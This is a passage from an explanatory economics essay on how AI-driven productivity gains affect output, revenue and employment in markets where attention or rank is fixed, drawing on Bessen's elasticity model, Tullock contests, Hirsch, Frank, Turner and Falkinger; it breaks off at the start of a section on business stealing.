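# Automation in Markets Where Attention or Rank Is Fixed: Productivity, Income and Jobs

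## When cheaper output creates jobs and when it does not

Automation, the use of machines for tasks that people did before, lowers the cost of what those tasks produce. In most markets, lower costs reduce prices and increase sales. Whether the trade then employs more or fewer people depends on how much sales grow. Economists have debated this effect in cloth, coal, steel and food, and now debate it for artificial intelligence (AI), which drafts contracts, writes articles and makes pictures at a small fraction of the former cost.

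Some markets have little room for larger sales. In an *attention market*, sellers compete for people's limited time or notice, and either the audience or advertisers pay for it. In other markets, people pay for help in winning something that not everyone can have, such as a lawsuit, which only one side can win, or one of a fixed number of grants. Economists call such things *positional goods* because their value depends on how they rank against what others have. AI can increase the number of articles, briefs and applications in these markets without increasing the time people have or the number of grants available.

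A market's volume of output, the money it takes in over a period (its *revenue pool*) and the number of people it employs can move in different directions, but discussions of AI and jobs often conflate them. For example, the number of new books can jump while sales stay flat and fewer people make a living from writing.

### From productivity to employment

*Demand elasticity* is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If people buy 2% more haircuts when the price falls by 1%, the elasticity is 2. Economists call demand elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

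Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the link between productivity and employment in a few lines. Each worker makes A units, so L workers make q = A × L. Labour is the only cost, and competition pushes the price down to that cost, so with a wage of w the price is p = w/A. Buyers take a quantity D(p) at that price. Since sellers make what buyers take, employment is

L = D(p) / A.

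A rise in A therefore acts on employment twice. It raises the bottom of the fraction, because each unit now needs less labour, and it raises the top, because the price falls and people buy more. If the elasticity is a constant, e, and the wage stays put, output grows with A to the power e, and employment moves with A to the power (e − 1). Everything turns on whether e is above or below 1. Here is what happens when productivity doubles and the price halves:

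| Demand elasticity | Output | Revenue pool | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | four times as large | doubles | doubles |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.3 | up 23% | down 38% | down 38% |
| 0 | unchanged | halves | halves |

The last two columns agree because in this simple model all the revenue goes to wages. Output predicts neither well, since it rises by almost a quarter in the row where more than a third of the workers lose their jobs.

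*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the economist Alex Imas, illustrates the bottom row with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. Each worker then becomes able to make ten. The firm fires nine of them if customers still want about ten calculators a day, but it hires if the lower price brings in enough new customers.

The formula assumes that labour is the only cost and that sellers pass on every saving, but either assumption may not hold in a real market. Suppose wages make up half of a product's cost, and materials, rent and machines the other half. A 1% gain in labour productivity then lowers the price by only 0.5%, and employment rises only if the elasticity is above 2. In general, the threshold is one divided by labour's share of the cost. If a seller with no close rivals keeps the whole saving as profit, the price stays the same, so sales do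 not rise and the 1% gain reduces employment by about 1%.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Elasticities do not stay constant for long, and Bessen's main contribution is to show how much they changed in the American textile, steel and car industries. These industries had more decades of growing employment than of shrinking employment, even though productivity rose quickly throughout. In cotton textiles, labour productivity rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so producing it took over three times the labour. Employment later fell, and between 1958 and 2011 the number of production workers dropped from over 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven textiles and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in primary steel.

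Buyers became less responsive to price cuts. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Early on, each price cut added more than enough sales to keep displaced workers employed, but later cuts added almost none.

The explanation goes back to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same good differently for different uses. If stone gets cheaper, builders who already use it gain, and others begin to use it in place of brick or to pave roads. Bessen applies this to cloth. People value a first set of clothes much more than draperies. While cloth is expensive, they buy it for only a few uses, so a price cut opens up many new uses relative to existing sales. Once cloth is cheap, people have already bought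 it for nearly everything they want it for, so further price cuts add little to sales.

If the values of the possible uses follow an exponential distribution, one of several for which Bessen proves the result, then the share of uses worth more than the price p is exp(−λp), where λ is a constant. The elasticity is λp, so it falls in proportion to the price. It reaches 1 when p = 1/λ, at which point buyers have taken about 37% of all they would take if the good were free. Productivity gains add jobs before that point and remove them after it, even though most of the possible growth in volume is still to come.

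Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. The model accounts for over 98% of the variation in consumption per head, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since almost any smooth curve fits series that climb for a century. The model also leaves out foreign trade, and actual employment dropped below its predictions when imports grew, after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles. Rising incomes are the obvious rival explanation for the early boom. They surely mattered, but Bessen points out that prices changed far more. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per head in the United States rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton rose more than eight hundredfold and the price of cotton cloth fell about as far.

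### The Jevons argument

The hopeful reading of this history is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In the 1860s English leaders worried that the country would run out of coal, and some took comfort in engines that burned less of it. Jevons replied in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient engines would make coal power cheaper, so industry would find new uses for it and the country would burn more coal. According to NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025), Jevons argued in the same chapter that new machinery throws people out of work "for the moment", but that demand for the cheaper products rises so much that employment eventually grows.

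Jevons was in effect saying that e is greater than 1. This is an empirical claim about particular markets, and it is often false, even for energy. NPR reports that most economists who study efficient cars and appliances find that people use them more, but not enough to cancel the energy savings.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, applied the argument to professional work in *The Jevons Employment Effect From AI* (28 April 2026). He argues that lawyers, accountants and consultants do many different tasks, and that AI makes some of them cheaper. Because "when things get cheaper, demand goes up," the market for their services expands, and the number of firms and workers grows. Slok calls this the "Jevons employment effect" and concludes with little hedging that AI will raise both productivity and employment.

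Higher demand creates jobs only if it rises by more than output per worker. For cheaper output to have this effect, according to NPR, workers must become more productive, the gain must reach buyers as lower prices, and buyers must respond strongly. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave NPR an example of each outcome. Jets made pilots far more productive, flying became cheaper, and people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots. Tractors also made farmers far more productive, but people eat only so much, and farming's share of American workers fell from 40% around 1900 to less than 2% today.

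There is fairly good evidence that AI raises productivity. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments and reports gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in real workplaces, mostly on simple tasks. If a 25% gain were fully passed on to buyers as lower prices, employment would fall by about 14% at a price elasticity of demand of 0.3 and rise by 25% at an elasticity of 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the outcome open for the same reason. Employment or wages can rise if demand for the output grows at least as much as output per worker, and firms may cut either if it does not.

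Cheaper output also creates jobs only if people still do part of the work, which Slok's note takes for granted. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), an occupation grows only where demand is elastic and technology does not easily substitute for labour. Bessen agrees that demand for the product no longer matters to employment if machines replace people completely, but plays down the danger: of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation had largely eliminated only one by 2010, the elevator operator. The machines of that period could each do only a few tasks, so this record is weaker evidence about AI than about another machine of the same kind. Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job also affects the firm's incentives, since automating the last remaining task saves a whole salary and automating one of twenty does not.

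Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the optimistic argument a week after Slok. He suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). This leaves out the elasticity. Under the formula, a tenfold rise in productivity reduces employment unless the elasticity is at least 1. At 0.3, employment falls by 80%, even if the remaining fifth of workers are fully occupied.

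Amodei also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unfamiliar ways. Bessen's model partly counters this worry, because faster progress means faster job growth where demand is elastic. But the model has no delays, and Lichtenberg is right that firms need time to find new customers and workers need time to retrain. Faster progress also satiates demand sooner. Demand for cotton cloth took more than a century to go from elastic to inelastic, and demand for a service whose cost falls tenfold in a few years could go through much of the same change within one career.

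Slok's chart of the employment effect is labeled "Illustration" and plots no data. His other charts show falling unemployment among the young and a record number of new businesses. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 5.6% in March 2026. Yet 42.5% of recent graduates were underemployed at the end of 2025, the highest share since 2020, and a national unemployment rate cannot show whether law or accounting firms are hiring. Using payroll records, which come closer to showing this, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no general loss of jobs, but employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind that of their peers. This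 fits Slok's optimism about overall employment better than it fits the claim about the young.

Angelo also asks whether there is a large unmet demand for cheaper legal memos and financial models, or whether most of the people who wanted them were already buying, and the argument depends on the answer.

### Three kinds of bounded market

*The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, an essay replying to the optimists, names tax preparation, freelance video editing and legal document review as "bounded markets" in which productivity gains turn fairly directly into fewer jobs. These are good examples, but something different limits each market.

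Tax preparation is a case of satiated demand. A household files one return a year and would still file only one at half the price. Output therefore stays the same, total revenue falls with the price, and the number of preparers falls with revenue. Bessen describes the same pattern in the late stage of the cloth industry, when demand for cloth was also satiated.

Viewers' attention limits the video market. Editors with AI tools can make ten times as many videos, and if each costs almost nothing to make, the number has no obvious ceiling. But the audience has no more hours than before, and advertisers do not increase their budgets because there are more videos to advertise beside. A new video therefore earns money largely at the expense of other videos. If 10,000 videos share $100 million, they average $10,000 each; with 100,000 videos, the average falls to $1,000.

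Document review belongs to lawsuits, where the limit is the number of winners. A law firm that can search ten times as many documents has good reason to do it, chiefly because the firm on the other side can do it as well, and to a large extent the two efforts cancel out. The searching can grow for as long as it keeps getting cheaper. What clients will pay for it cannot grow in the same way, because no sensible client spends more on a case than is at stake in it. Bessen mentions that as software for searching legal documents spread, the employment of paralegals went up. That would be odd if demand for document review were satiated like demand for tax returns. It is less odd in a contest, where there is always a use for one more search. (It is also a mere correlation, from before the current generation of AI.)

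So output stops growing when demand is satiated, but has no natural limit when attention or rank is scarce. If buyers in an attention market or a contest spend a fixed total whatever the price of each item, the quantity they buy is inversely proportional to the price, which is an elasticity of 1. In the simple model, employment does not change at that elasticity, as the table shows. A fixed revenue pool therefore rules out the growth that Slok is counting on, but does not by itself destroy jobs. Whether jobs disappear depends on who receives the money.

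### Employment, revenue and wages

A piece of bookkeeping makes this precise. The *labour share* is the part of a market's revenue that goes to workers, counting the earnings of the self-employed. Total pay is the labour share times the revenue pool, and it is also the number of workers times the average wage. Therefore

employment = labour share × revenue pool / wage.

This is an accounting identity, true by definition in every market, so it can't be used to predict job losses without a reason to expect a particular term to change. Any forecast of job losses must involve a change in at least one of the three terms. In the simple model of competitive pricing, the labour share was 1 and the wage was constant, so only the revenue pool could change. AI can also change the labour share, if firms spend on computing what they used to spend on staff or keep the saving as profit.

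A market with revenue of $100 million, a labour share of 60% and an average wage of $60,000 employs 1,000 people. If demand is satiated and competition halves revenue, it employs 500. If revenue stays at $100 million but the labour share falls to 30%, it also employs 500, but the job losses don't show up in sales figures. If the average wage also falls to $30,000, all 1,000 people keep their jobs at half the pay.

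By July 2026, Slok was proposing that AI is compressing wages while leaving the number of jobs intact, according to *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This view is much gloomier than the April note, and a count of jobs alone would not show the effect on wages.

The identity covers one market at a time. Customers who save money on tax returns spend it on something else, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the resulting hiring may occur in another sector. A loss of jobs among tax preparers therefore does not necessarily mean a loss of jobs across the economy. Assuming that it does treats the total amount of work as fixed, an error economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy.

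A revenue pool is also never completely fixed. Cheaper legal help may persuade people to sue when they would otherwise have let the matter drop, which brings new money into the market. People in a single occupation can serve several kinds of market. The accountant in Slok's note prepares tax returns, for which demand is almost fully met, but also reconciles books, which a small business may have been doing badly or not at all because it could not afford an accountant.

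## Competition for rank and why rivals' efforts cancel out

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why people in rich countries kept wanting economic growth even though it disappointed them. Hirsch divided the economy into material and positional parts. In the material economy, machines and better methods let each worker produce more without lowering quality, so supply can keep growing. The positional economy consists of goods, jobs and social positions that stay scarce however productive people become, or that get worse as more people use them.

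Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, finds that all of Hirsch's examples are fixed or nearly fixed in supply, at least in the short or medium term and if quality is to be maintained. The reasons vary. Nobody can produce another Old Master, and a status symbol stops conferring status once everyone owns one. An undiscovered resort may be just as beautiful after the crowds arrive, but it no longer offers the seclusion that attracted them.

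Hirsch expected that when growth lets more people compete for things in limited supply, those things will become crowded, go to the highest bidder, or go to whoever gets through an ever longer selection process. Suppose three attractive jobs are open and the three best-qualified applicants get them. If every applicant first studies for another year, the ranking does not change, and the same three people get the same jobs a year later. Hirsch concluded that such competition tends to waste effort. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), the Harvard Crimson's review of Hirsch's book, compares this competition to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe for a better view, and soon everyone else is on tiptoe too.

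Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, criticizes Hirsch for seeing positional goods everywhere. Only 500 people can run the Fortune 500 companies, but the number of companies is not fixed, and neither is the number of good jobs in each. This is a fair objection, and it also applies to AI forecasts that treat a whole profession as a competition for a fixed prize, which rules out growth by assumption.

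### Positional externalities

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, shifted the emphasis from fixed supply to how a good compares with others of its kind. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, illustrates this with two imaginary choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house, which is larger than the neighbours'. The second is between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one, and most people take the four weeks. Rank matters more for houses than for holidays, so people work too much and spend too much of their income on houses.

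The harm comes through what Frank calls a positional externality, in which one person's purchase hurts others by changing what they are compared with. Frank (2004), *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, gives the example of a job interview. If some candidates buy expensive tailored suits, the others look worse and may have to buy them too. Once they all have, each has the same chance of getting the job as before but less money. Frank compares this to a military arms race.

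This competition doesn't require envy. A family that cares nothing about the size of its house may still have to match its neighbours' spending to live near a decent school. Tyssedal argues more generally that people will compete wastefully for anything desirable in fixed supply, such as access to the seashore, even if nobody cares about rank.

Frank's evidence concerns what he calls expenditure cascades, in which the rich build bigger houses, those just below them follow, and so on down the scale. The median new American house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to over 2,300 in 2000, while the median family's real income barely changed. Frank and two colleagues also compared 181 school districts, measuring inequality as the ratio of 95th-percentile to median family income. Each one-point rise in this ratio was associated with a $38,000 higher median house price, in a sample where prices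 averaged just under $125,000. This difference is large, but it is only a correlation with prices. Rich families bidding up the price of scarce land would also produce it, even if nobody changed their idea of an acceptable house.

Frank proposes taxing positional spending like pollution. Higher tax rates on top earners would slow their spending, and since they would all cut back together, they would keep their rank and lose little. An earlier version, whose proceeds Frank called "money for nothing", was a progressive tax on consumption with rates rising from 20% to 70%.

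In *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, McClure and Lee (2024) object that luxuries become necessities over time. Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1909, when hardly anyone but the wealthy bought one. By 1924 it cost about $260, and nearly half of American households had one. A tax on such luxuries might have stopped this process at the start. Frank had answered a similar criticism in 2006 by saying that the tax would move spending from consumption to investment, where firms innovate too. McClure and Lee reply that consumption and investment can't be separated so neatly, because firms learn what to invest in from what consumers buy.

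The objection works well for cars, because a Model T takes you just as far when your neighbour has one, but it does not work for a fixed prize, because mass production cannot create a second winner of the same lawsuit. The main weakness of Frank's tax is that it would fall on both kinds of spending. Kashdan and Klein, in *Assume the Positional*, add that leisure and government activity may also be positional, in which case the tax would shift some of the competition into those areas. Curbing the competition can also hurt the rich. *Cardinal Sins?* models status competition and finds that the allocation with the highest total welfare can leave them worse off than the competition did.

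### The arithmetic of a contest

The interview suit example shows that rivals' efforts can cancel out, but not how much rivals spend or what happens when suits get cheaper. To answer those questions, economists use a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. In a *contest*, each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize, and the spending does not change the size of the prize. In Tullock's version, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a rival that supplies a quarter of the effort wins a quarter of the time.

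Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each unit of effort costs c. If one rival buys x units and the others together buy Y, its expected profit is

V × x / (x + Y) − c × x.

One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by Y / (x + Y)². It keeps buying until the value of that extra chance has fallen to the cost of the unit:

V × Y / (x + Y)² = c.

Since the rivals are equal, they all buy the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x and total effort is nx. Putting these into the equation gives

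x = (n − 1)V / (n²c).

Each rival therefore spends c × x = (n − 1)V / n², and all n of them together spend

(n − 1)V / n.

The amount each rival spends does not depend on the cost of effort, c. If four rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 18.75 and together they spend 75. At a cost of 1 per unit, each buys 18.75 units of effort. If the cost falls to 0.5, each buys twice as much effort, 37.5 units, but still spends 18.75 and still wins one time in four.

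When all rivals pay the same price for effort, a rival that supplies a quarter of the total effort accounts for a quarter of the total spending. Its chance of winning therefore depends only on how much it and the others spend. The price determines how much effort that money buys, but it gives no rival a reason to spend more or less.

Economists use the term *rent dissipation* when rivals use up a prize's value by competing for it. In this model, dissipation rises with the number of rivals. Two rivals together spend 50 on a prize of 100, four spend 75 and ten spend 90. When effort gets cheaper, each rival has an incentive to work harder. If one of four rivals doubled its effort and the others didn't change theirs, its chance of winning would rise from 25% to 40%. But the others have the same incentive, and once they also double their effort, its chance returns to 25%.

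The assumption that chances of winning are proportional to effort has theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the ways of deriving such functions into four types and report that Tullock's can be derived in all four. The model is less reliable at predicting how much rivals spend. According to Dickson et al., people in laboratory contests routinely spend more than the model predicts, while spending in some real contests with large stakes seems too small. They explain this by arguing that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they stand to win. This affects how much of the prize the rivals use up, but it doesn't change the effect of cheaper effort, because rivals still face the same choice between sums of money after the price of effort halves, however they value money.

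### From spending to jobs

As before, employment equals the labour share times the revenue pool, divided by the wage. In a contest, the revenue pool is what the rivals spend. If four firms competing for a $100 million prize together spend $75 million, all on staff who earn $75,000 each, they employ 1,000 people.

Now an AI tool doubles what each worker can do. The cost of a unit of effort halves, the firms buy twice as much of it, and they still spend $75 million on the same 1,000 people. This is the elasticity-of-1 case from the table in the previous section, and here it results from the contest itself.

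Suppose instead that the AI does work in place of the staff, and that the firms find it cheapest to produce effort by spending 60% of their money on computing. They still spend $75 million, but $45 million of it goes to whoever sells the computing and only $30 million to staff, so they employ 400 people. The contest is probably fiercer than before, but the firms are no richer, since each spends as much and wins as often.

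The labour share can also rise. Suppose each unit of effort requires both an hour of a person's time, at $60, and an hour of computing, at $40, and neither can replace the other. The four firms then spend 60% of their $75 million on staff and employ 600 people. If the price of computing falls to $10 an hour, staff account for 86% of the cost, and the firms employ about 860 people, because they put their savings on computing back into the contest and spend most of them on staff. Cheaper effort can therefore cut or raise employment in a contest, depending on whether AI replaces workers or has to be used alongside them.

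### When cheaper effort changes the spending

The analysis so far has assumed equal rivals, a constant cost per unit of effort and a fixed prize. The table shows how halving the cost of effort affects total spending under other assumptions. The basic prize is 100 in every row.

| Contest | Spending before | Spending after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four equal rivals | 75 | 75 |
| Two rivals, only one of which gets the cheaper effort | 50 | 44 |
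| Four rivals, each unit of effort harder than the last | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Four rivals, prize grows with their effort | 100 | 150 |
| Four rivals who search without limit | 100 | 100 |
| Four rivals who search at most ten times each | under 40 | under 20 |

**Unequal access.** If two rivals for a prize worth V pay c₁ and c₂ per unit of effort, they buy effort in inverse proportion to those costs. Each therefore spends the same amount, and together they spend 2c₁c₂V / (c₁ + c₂)². When one side's cost is half the other's, it wins two times in three, and total spending is 0.44V, compared with 0.50V when costs are equal. When its cost is a tenth of the other's, it wins 91% of the time, and total spending is only 0.17V. Spending falls because the weaker side has little reason to compete, so the stronger side doesn't need to spend much either.

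Expected profits explain why such tools spread. With a prize of 100, two equal rivals can each expect to make 25. If one makes its effort cheaper first, it can expect 44 and the other 11. Once the other catches up, both are back at 25, so neither has gained from the tool, although each had good reason to buy it. With three rivals, one that falls behind may not catch up. If two halve their costs and the third does not, the third does best to spend nothing. The market then loses an employer, and total spending falls from 67 to 50.

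Costs are often convex, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs a firm more than the last, because good staff are scarce and tired people work badly. If cost rises with the square of effort, four rivals together spend 37.5 instead of 75. Halving the cost of every unit still leaves spending unchanged, although effort now rises by only 41%. But AI may also keep the cost per unit from rising, since a firm can run the hundredth copy of a program as easily as the first. If it stops the rise completely, spending returns to 75. Spending falls if effort comes to matter less to the result, for instance because every entry is so polished that the judges can hardly tell them apart.

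The prize can grow if rivals create something of value while they compete. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, includes the case of people who produce something together and then divide it according to how much each has worked. In the table, each unit of effort adds 0.25 to the prize. When a unit of effort costs 1, the rivals spend 100 and the prize grows to 125. When it costs 0.5, they triple their effort, spending 150, and the prize grows to 175. In this case cheaper effort brings in more money, as the optimists about AI and jobs expect.

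Many real prizes are of this mixed kind. Donald Hirsch, Fred Hirsch's son, writes in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche* that education helps people get ahead of one another but also makes whole economies more productive, so it is not purely positional. This mix makes it hard to predict how a profession will respond, which depends on how much of its work adds to the prize.

In many contests, rivals search for something, such as a design or a person to hire, and whoever finds the best one wins the prize. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, analyse rivals who each draw values at random, pay c per draw and stop when they are satisfied. In equilibrium, N rivals competing for a prize W accept a draw only if it falls in the top fraction Nc/W of possible values. With four rivals, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per draw, that is the top 4%. Each rival then makes 25 draws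 on average and spends 25, so together they spend 100, the whole prize. If the cost per draw halves, they hold out for the top 2%, make 50 draws each on average and again spend 100 in total.

This result is even starker than Tullock's, since the rivals can expect no profit at all, whatever a draw costs. But it needs unlimited search. When Ozdenoren and Erkurt limit the number of draws, the rivals can no longer compete all their profits away. The limit also changes what cheaper search does to spending. Four rivals with ten draws each can't spend more than 40 when a draw costs 1, or more than 20 when it costs 0.5. If a deadline or a page limit holds effort down, lower costs become real savings, and the payroll can shrink even if AI replaces nobody. (A deadline is a weak limit if the AI also makes each draw faster.)

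**Showing ability.** People also compete by doing costly things that reveal how able they are, which economists call signalling. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate what fraction of the benefit people use up in this way. For a standard class of cases it is

β / (β + σ),

where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived ability and σ measures how quickly the cost of signalling falls as ability rises. In the textbook case both are 1, and people waste half of the benefit. Making the signal easier or harder for everyone in the same proportion has no effect on this fraction, because people simply do more or less of it. Raising the stakes has no effect either, since costs and benefits rise together. When the signallers compete for a limited number of prizes, more candidates or fewer prizes increase the waste, and in one simple case the wasted fraction is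 (N − 1)/N, exactly as in Tullock's contest.

Under this formula, AI could also increase the waste if it helps weak candidates more than strong ones, because σ then falls and strong candidates must do more to stand out. With β at 1, a fall in σ from 1 to 0.5 raises the waste from 50% to 67%.

### Turner's argument that zero-sum jobs are safe

Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, used the idea that rivals' efforts cancel out to make a prediction about jobs. *Capitalism in the age of robots* (Turner, 2018) begins with 100 farmers who grow 100 units of food. When they become twice as productive, 50 of them can grow the same amount. In the usual story, the other 50 go to work in factories, and the economy produces twice as much. But they might instead become domestic servants, whose work is hard to automate, and productivity growth would slow.

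Or 25 of them might become criminals and the other 25 police. Everyone is busy, and the police are necessary once there are criminals, but there is no more food than before and nobody is better off. Turner calls such work zero-sum because more skill and effort on one side only offset more on the other.

Turner finds a great deal of zero-sum activity in modern economies. His list includes cybercriminals and the experts who fight them, divorce and injury lawyers, tax accountants and the officials who check their work, advertisers, lobbyists, political campaigners, much financial trading, and think tanks with opposing views. He adds part of higher education and fashion design, since people use degrees to outrank one another and new fashions mostly displace old ones. Turner doesn't despise these jobs, and says he has spent much of his own career in them. In *The Zero-Sum Economy*, a shorter version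 of his argument published by Project Syndicate, he notes that a dedicated charity fundraiser may find the work deeply satisfying even if every donation would otherwise have gone to another good cause.

Official statistics treat this work rather arbitrarily. A divorce lawyer's fee counts towards national output because a household pays it, but a lawyer's work for a company adds nothing to real output. Many of the jobs are well paid, so they attract talented people. Turner thinks they are safer from automation than useful work is. If machines make farms, factories and warehouses more productive, employment there will fall, because people don't want enough extra goods to make up for it. But if AI searches for legal precedents, each side will search more thoroughly, as with document review. There may be "literally no limit" to the processing power lawyers use to support human judgment. The number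 of highly paid lawyers need not fall, although junior staff who search by hand may lose their jobs. Turner suggests that almost all human work might eventually be zero-sum.

Tullock's contest model supports the core of this argument. If the prize is fixed, both sides get the same tool and nothing limits their effort, they will use all the extra productivity against each other and spend as much as before. Farming lacks this mechanism. Turner is right that such rivalry protects jobs in a way that ordinary demand does not, which is easy to miss if one looks only at how much of a lawyer's work a machine can do.

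Turner's argument is weakest where it moves from demand for processing power to demand for people. The effort may have no limit, but the spending does, and the two sides pay for computing out of the same budget as their staff. Turner's conclusion holds if human judgment remains as large a part of the cost as before. He treats the loss of junior search jobs as an exception, but the same thing would happen to senior lawyers if a machine could supply judgment more cheaply, and zero-sum competition does not prevent that. Turner was speaking in 2018, when software could find precedents but could not write a decent argument from them, so it was more natural to assume that AI would only assist.

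Bitcoin mining, which is on Turner's own list, is a counterexample. Miners compete for newly issued coins by running computers, and each miner's chance of winning is roughly its share of the total computing power, as in Tullock's model. Turner cites an estimate that they use 30 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Morocco. As he would predict, better machines have not made the contest less intense. But miners spend mostly on chips and power, and the industry employs very few people for its size.

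The protection also fails when one side gets much better AI than the other, because both then spend less. It fails too when rules or deadlines cap what each side can do. These cases may be common. A large firm may have tools that a small one can't afford, and a court can limit the number of documents. Frank's job candidates would welcome a limit on what anyone may spend on a suit, and rivals in other contests have the same reason to want limits.

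The fact that rivals' efforts cancel out is not enough to support Turner's further claim that zero-sum work will take up a growing share of employment. New rivals can raise total spending only up to the value of the prize, so once there are four rivals, adding more can raise spending by at most a third. For employment in this work to grow further, either prizes must grow or wages must fall. Prizes could plausibly grow, since richer people have more to fight over in a divorce and richer companies have more to lose in a lawsuit. Wages could also plausibly fall if displaced workers crowd into these occupations, but then the jobs would not stay as well paid as Turner expects.

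Turner's figures are only suggestive. Finance and business services grew from 15% to 18% of American jobs in 20 years, and management and administration account for 17.6% of jobs and 30% of pay. These categories include much useful work, and he admits that the zero-sum part is hard to measure. The figures also come from a period when most of the software in these offices still needed someone to operate it.

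## Competition for a limited pool of attention

Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." He compared information to rabbits, which make lettuce scarcer as they multiply. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints this passage and another that bears directly on AI, in which Simon says that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. He suggested that his friends count their reading time when working out what their daily newspaper cost them. The result alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions.

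AI has reduced the effort of writing an article far more than the time it takes to read one. It can also summarise. Simon argued that machines that process information save people attention only if they take in more information than they put out.

Falkinger (2005), in *Limited Attention as the Scarce Resource in an Information-Rich Economy*, turned Simon's remark into a model in which firms first send out signals to get noticed, and those that succeed then compete for buyers' money. A buyer can notice only a certain number of products. Falkinger calls an economy below that limit information-poor, and there cheaper communication gives buyers more to choose from. Once the economy passes the limit and becomes information-rich, a newcomer either goes unnoticed or displaces another product from the buyer's attention. To be noticed, a signal must also make up a fixed fraction of all the signals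 reaching the buyer, so every firm has to signal more strongly as more firms enter.

If the fixed cost of reaching an audience falls tenfold in an economy that is already information-rich, the number of firms rises tenfold under Falkinger's illustrative cost function, and buyers notice a tenth as many products from each firm. A product needs a signal about three times as strong to be noticed. Buyers notice the same total number of products as before. As in Tullock's contest, firms make more effort but spend the same total amount on attracting buyers.

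Falkinger finds that people are better off in an information-rich economy than in an information-poor one, even though firms waste resources competing for attention, and proposes a tax on attention-seeking to reduce the waste. Anderson and de Palma (2012), in *Competition for attention in the information (overload) age*, also conclude that there is too much advertising overall. In their model, the volume of advertising reaches an upper limit as more industries start advertising, and an industry that becomes more profitable advertises more and takes a share of advertising from the others. They show in another model, where senders shout to be heard above one another, that making messages more expensive can leave every sender better off because each has less noise to overcome.

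### How many titles a market can support

A simpler model needs only two numbers. Let R be the revenue pool and F the cost of making one title, which could be a book, a song or a video. People go on making titles as long as the average title earns more than it costs. With N titles on sale, the average earns R/N, so entry stops when R/N = F, which gives

N = R / F.

If the pool is $100 million and a title costs $10,000 to make, the market supports 10,000 titles. If the cost falls to $1,000, the market supports 100,000 titles, and revenue per title falls from $10,000 to $1,000, as in the earlier video example. Economists call this fall *dilution*. Entry has already increased in publishing, where *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) finds that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025.

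As in a contest, total spending does not change, so whether jobs disappear depends on how much of it still goes to workers. If all of it goes to workers, at $50,000 a year each, the market employs 2,000 people before and after automation, but each now has to produce 50 titles a year instead of five.

A writer who keeps to the old methods does much worse than average, because each new title still costs $10,000 but now brings in $1,000. Existing titles stay on sale, since the money for them is already spent and any income is better than none. The damage therefore appears gradually, as the writer decides not to write new books.

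Greater appeal can protect such a writer. Suppose the audience divides its attention in proportion to appeal, just as Tullock's rivals divide the chances of winning, and an ordinary human-made title has an appeal of 1. If the cheap new titles are just as appealing, competition drives the revenue from one unit of appeal down to $1,000, and a writer with costs of $10,000 needs an appeal of 10 to break even. If the new titles have an appeal of 0.4, each must still earn $1,000, so a full unit of appeal earns $2,500. An ordinary human-made title then brings in $2,500, and the writer needs an appeal of 4.

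If the new titles have an appeal below 0.1, they can't cover their costs, so nobody makes them and the writer loses nothing. In this model, a writer survives if their work has at least as much appeal per dollar of cost as the new titles. A tool that cuts costs to a tenth therefore threatens only writers whose work is less than ten times as appealing as what the tool produces.

### Business stealing and market expansion

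The model so far assumes that new titles bring in no new money. But a new title takes some of its sales from rivals (*business stealing*) and makes others to people who would otherwise have bought nothing in that market (*market expansion*). Economists often separate the two with a demand model called the nested logit.

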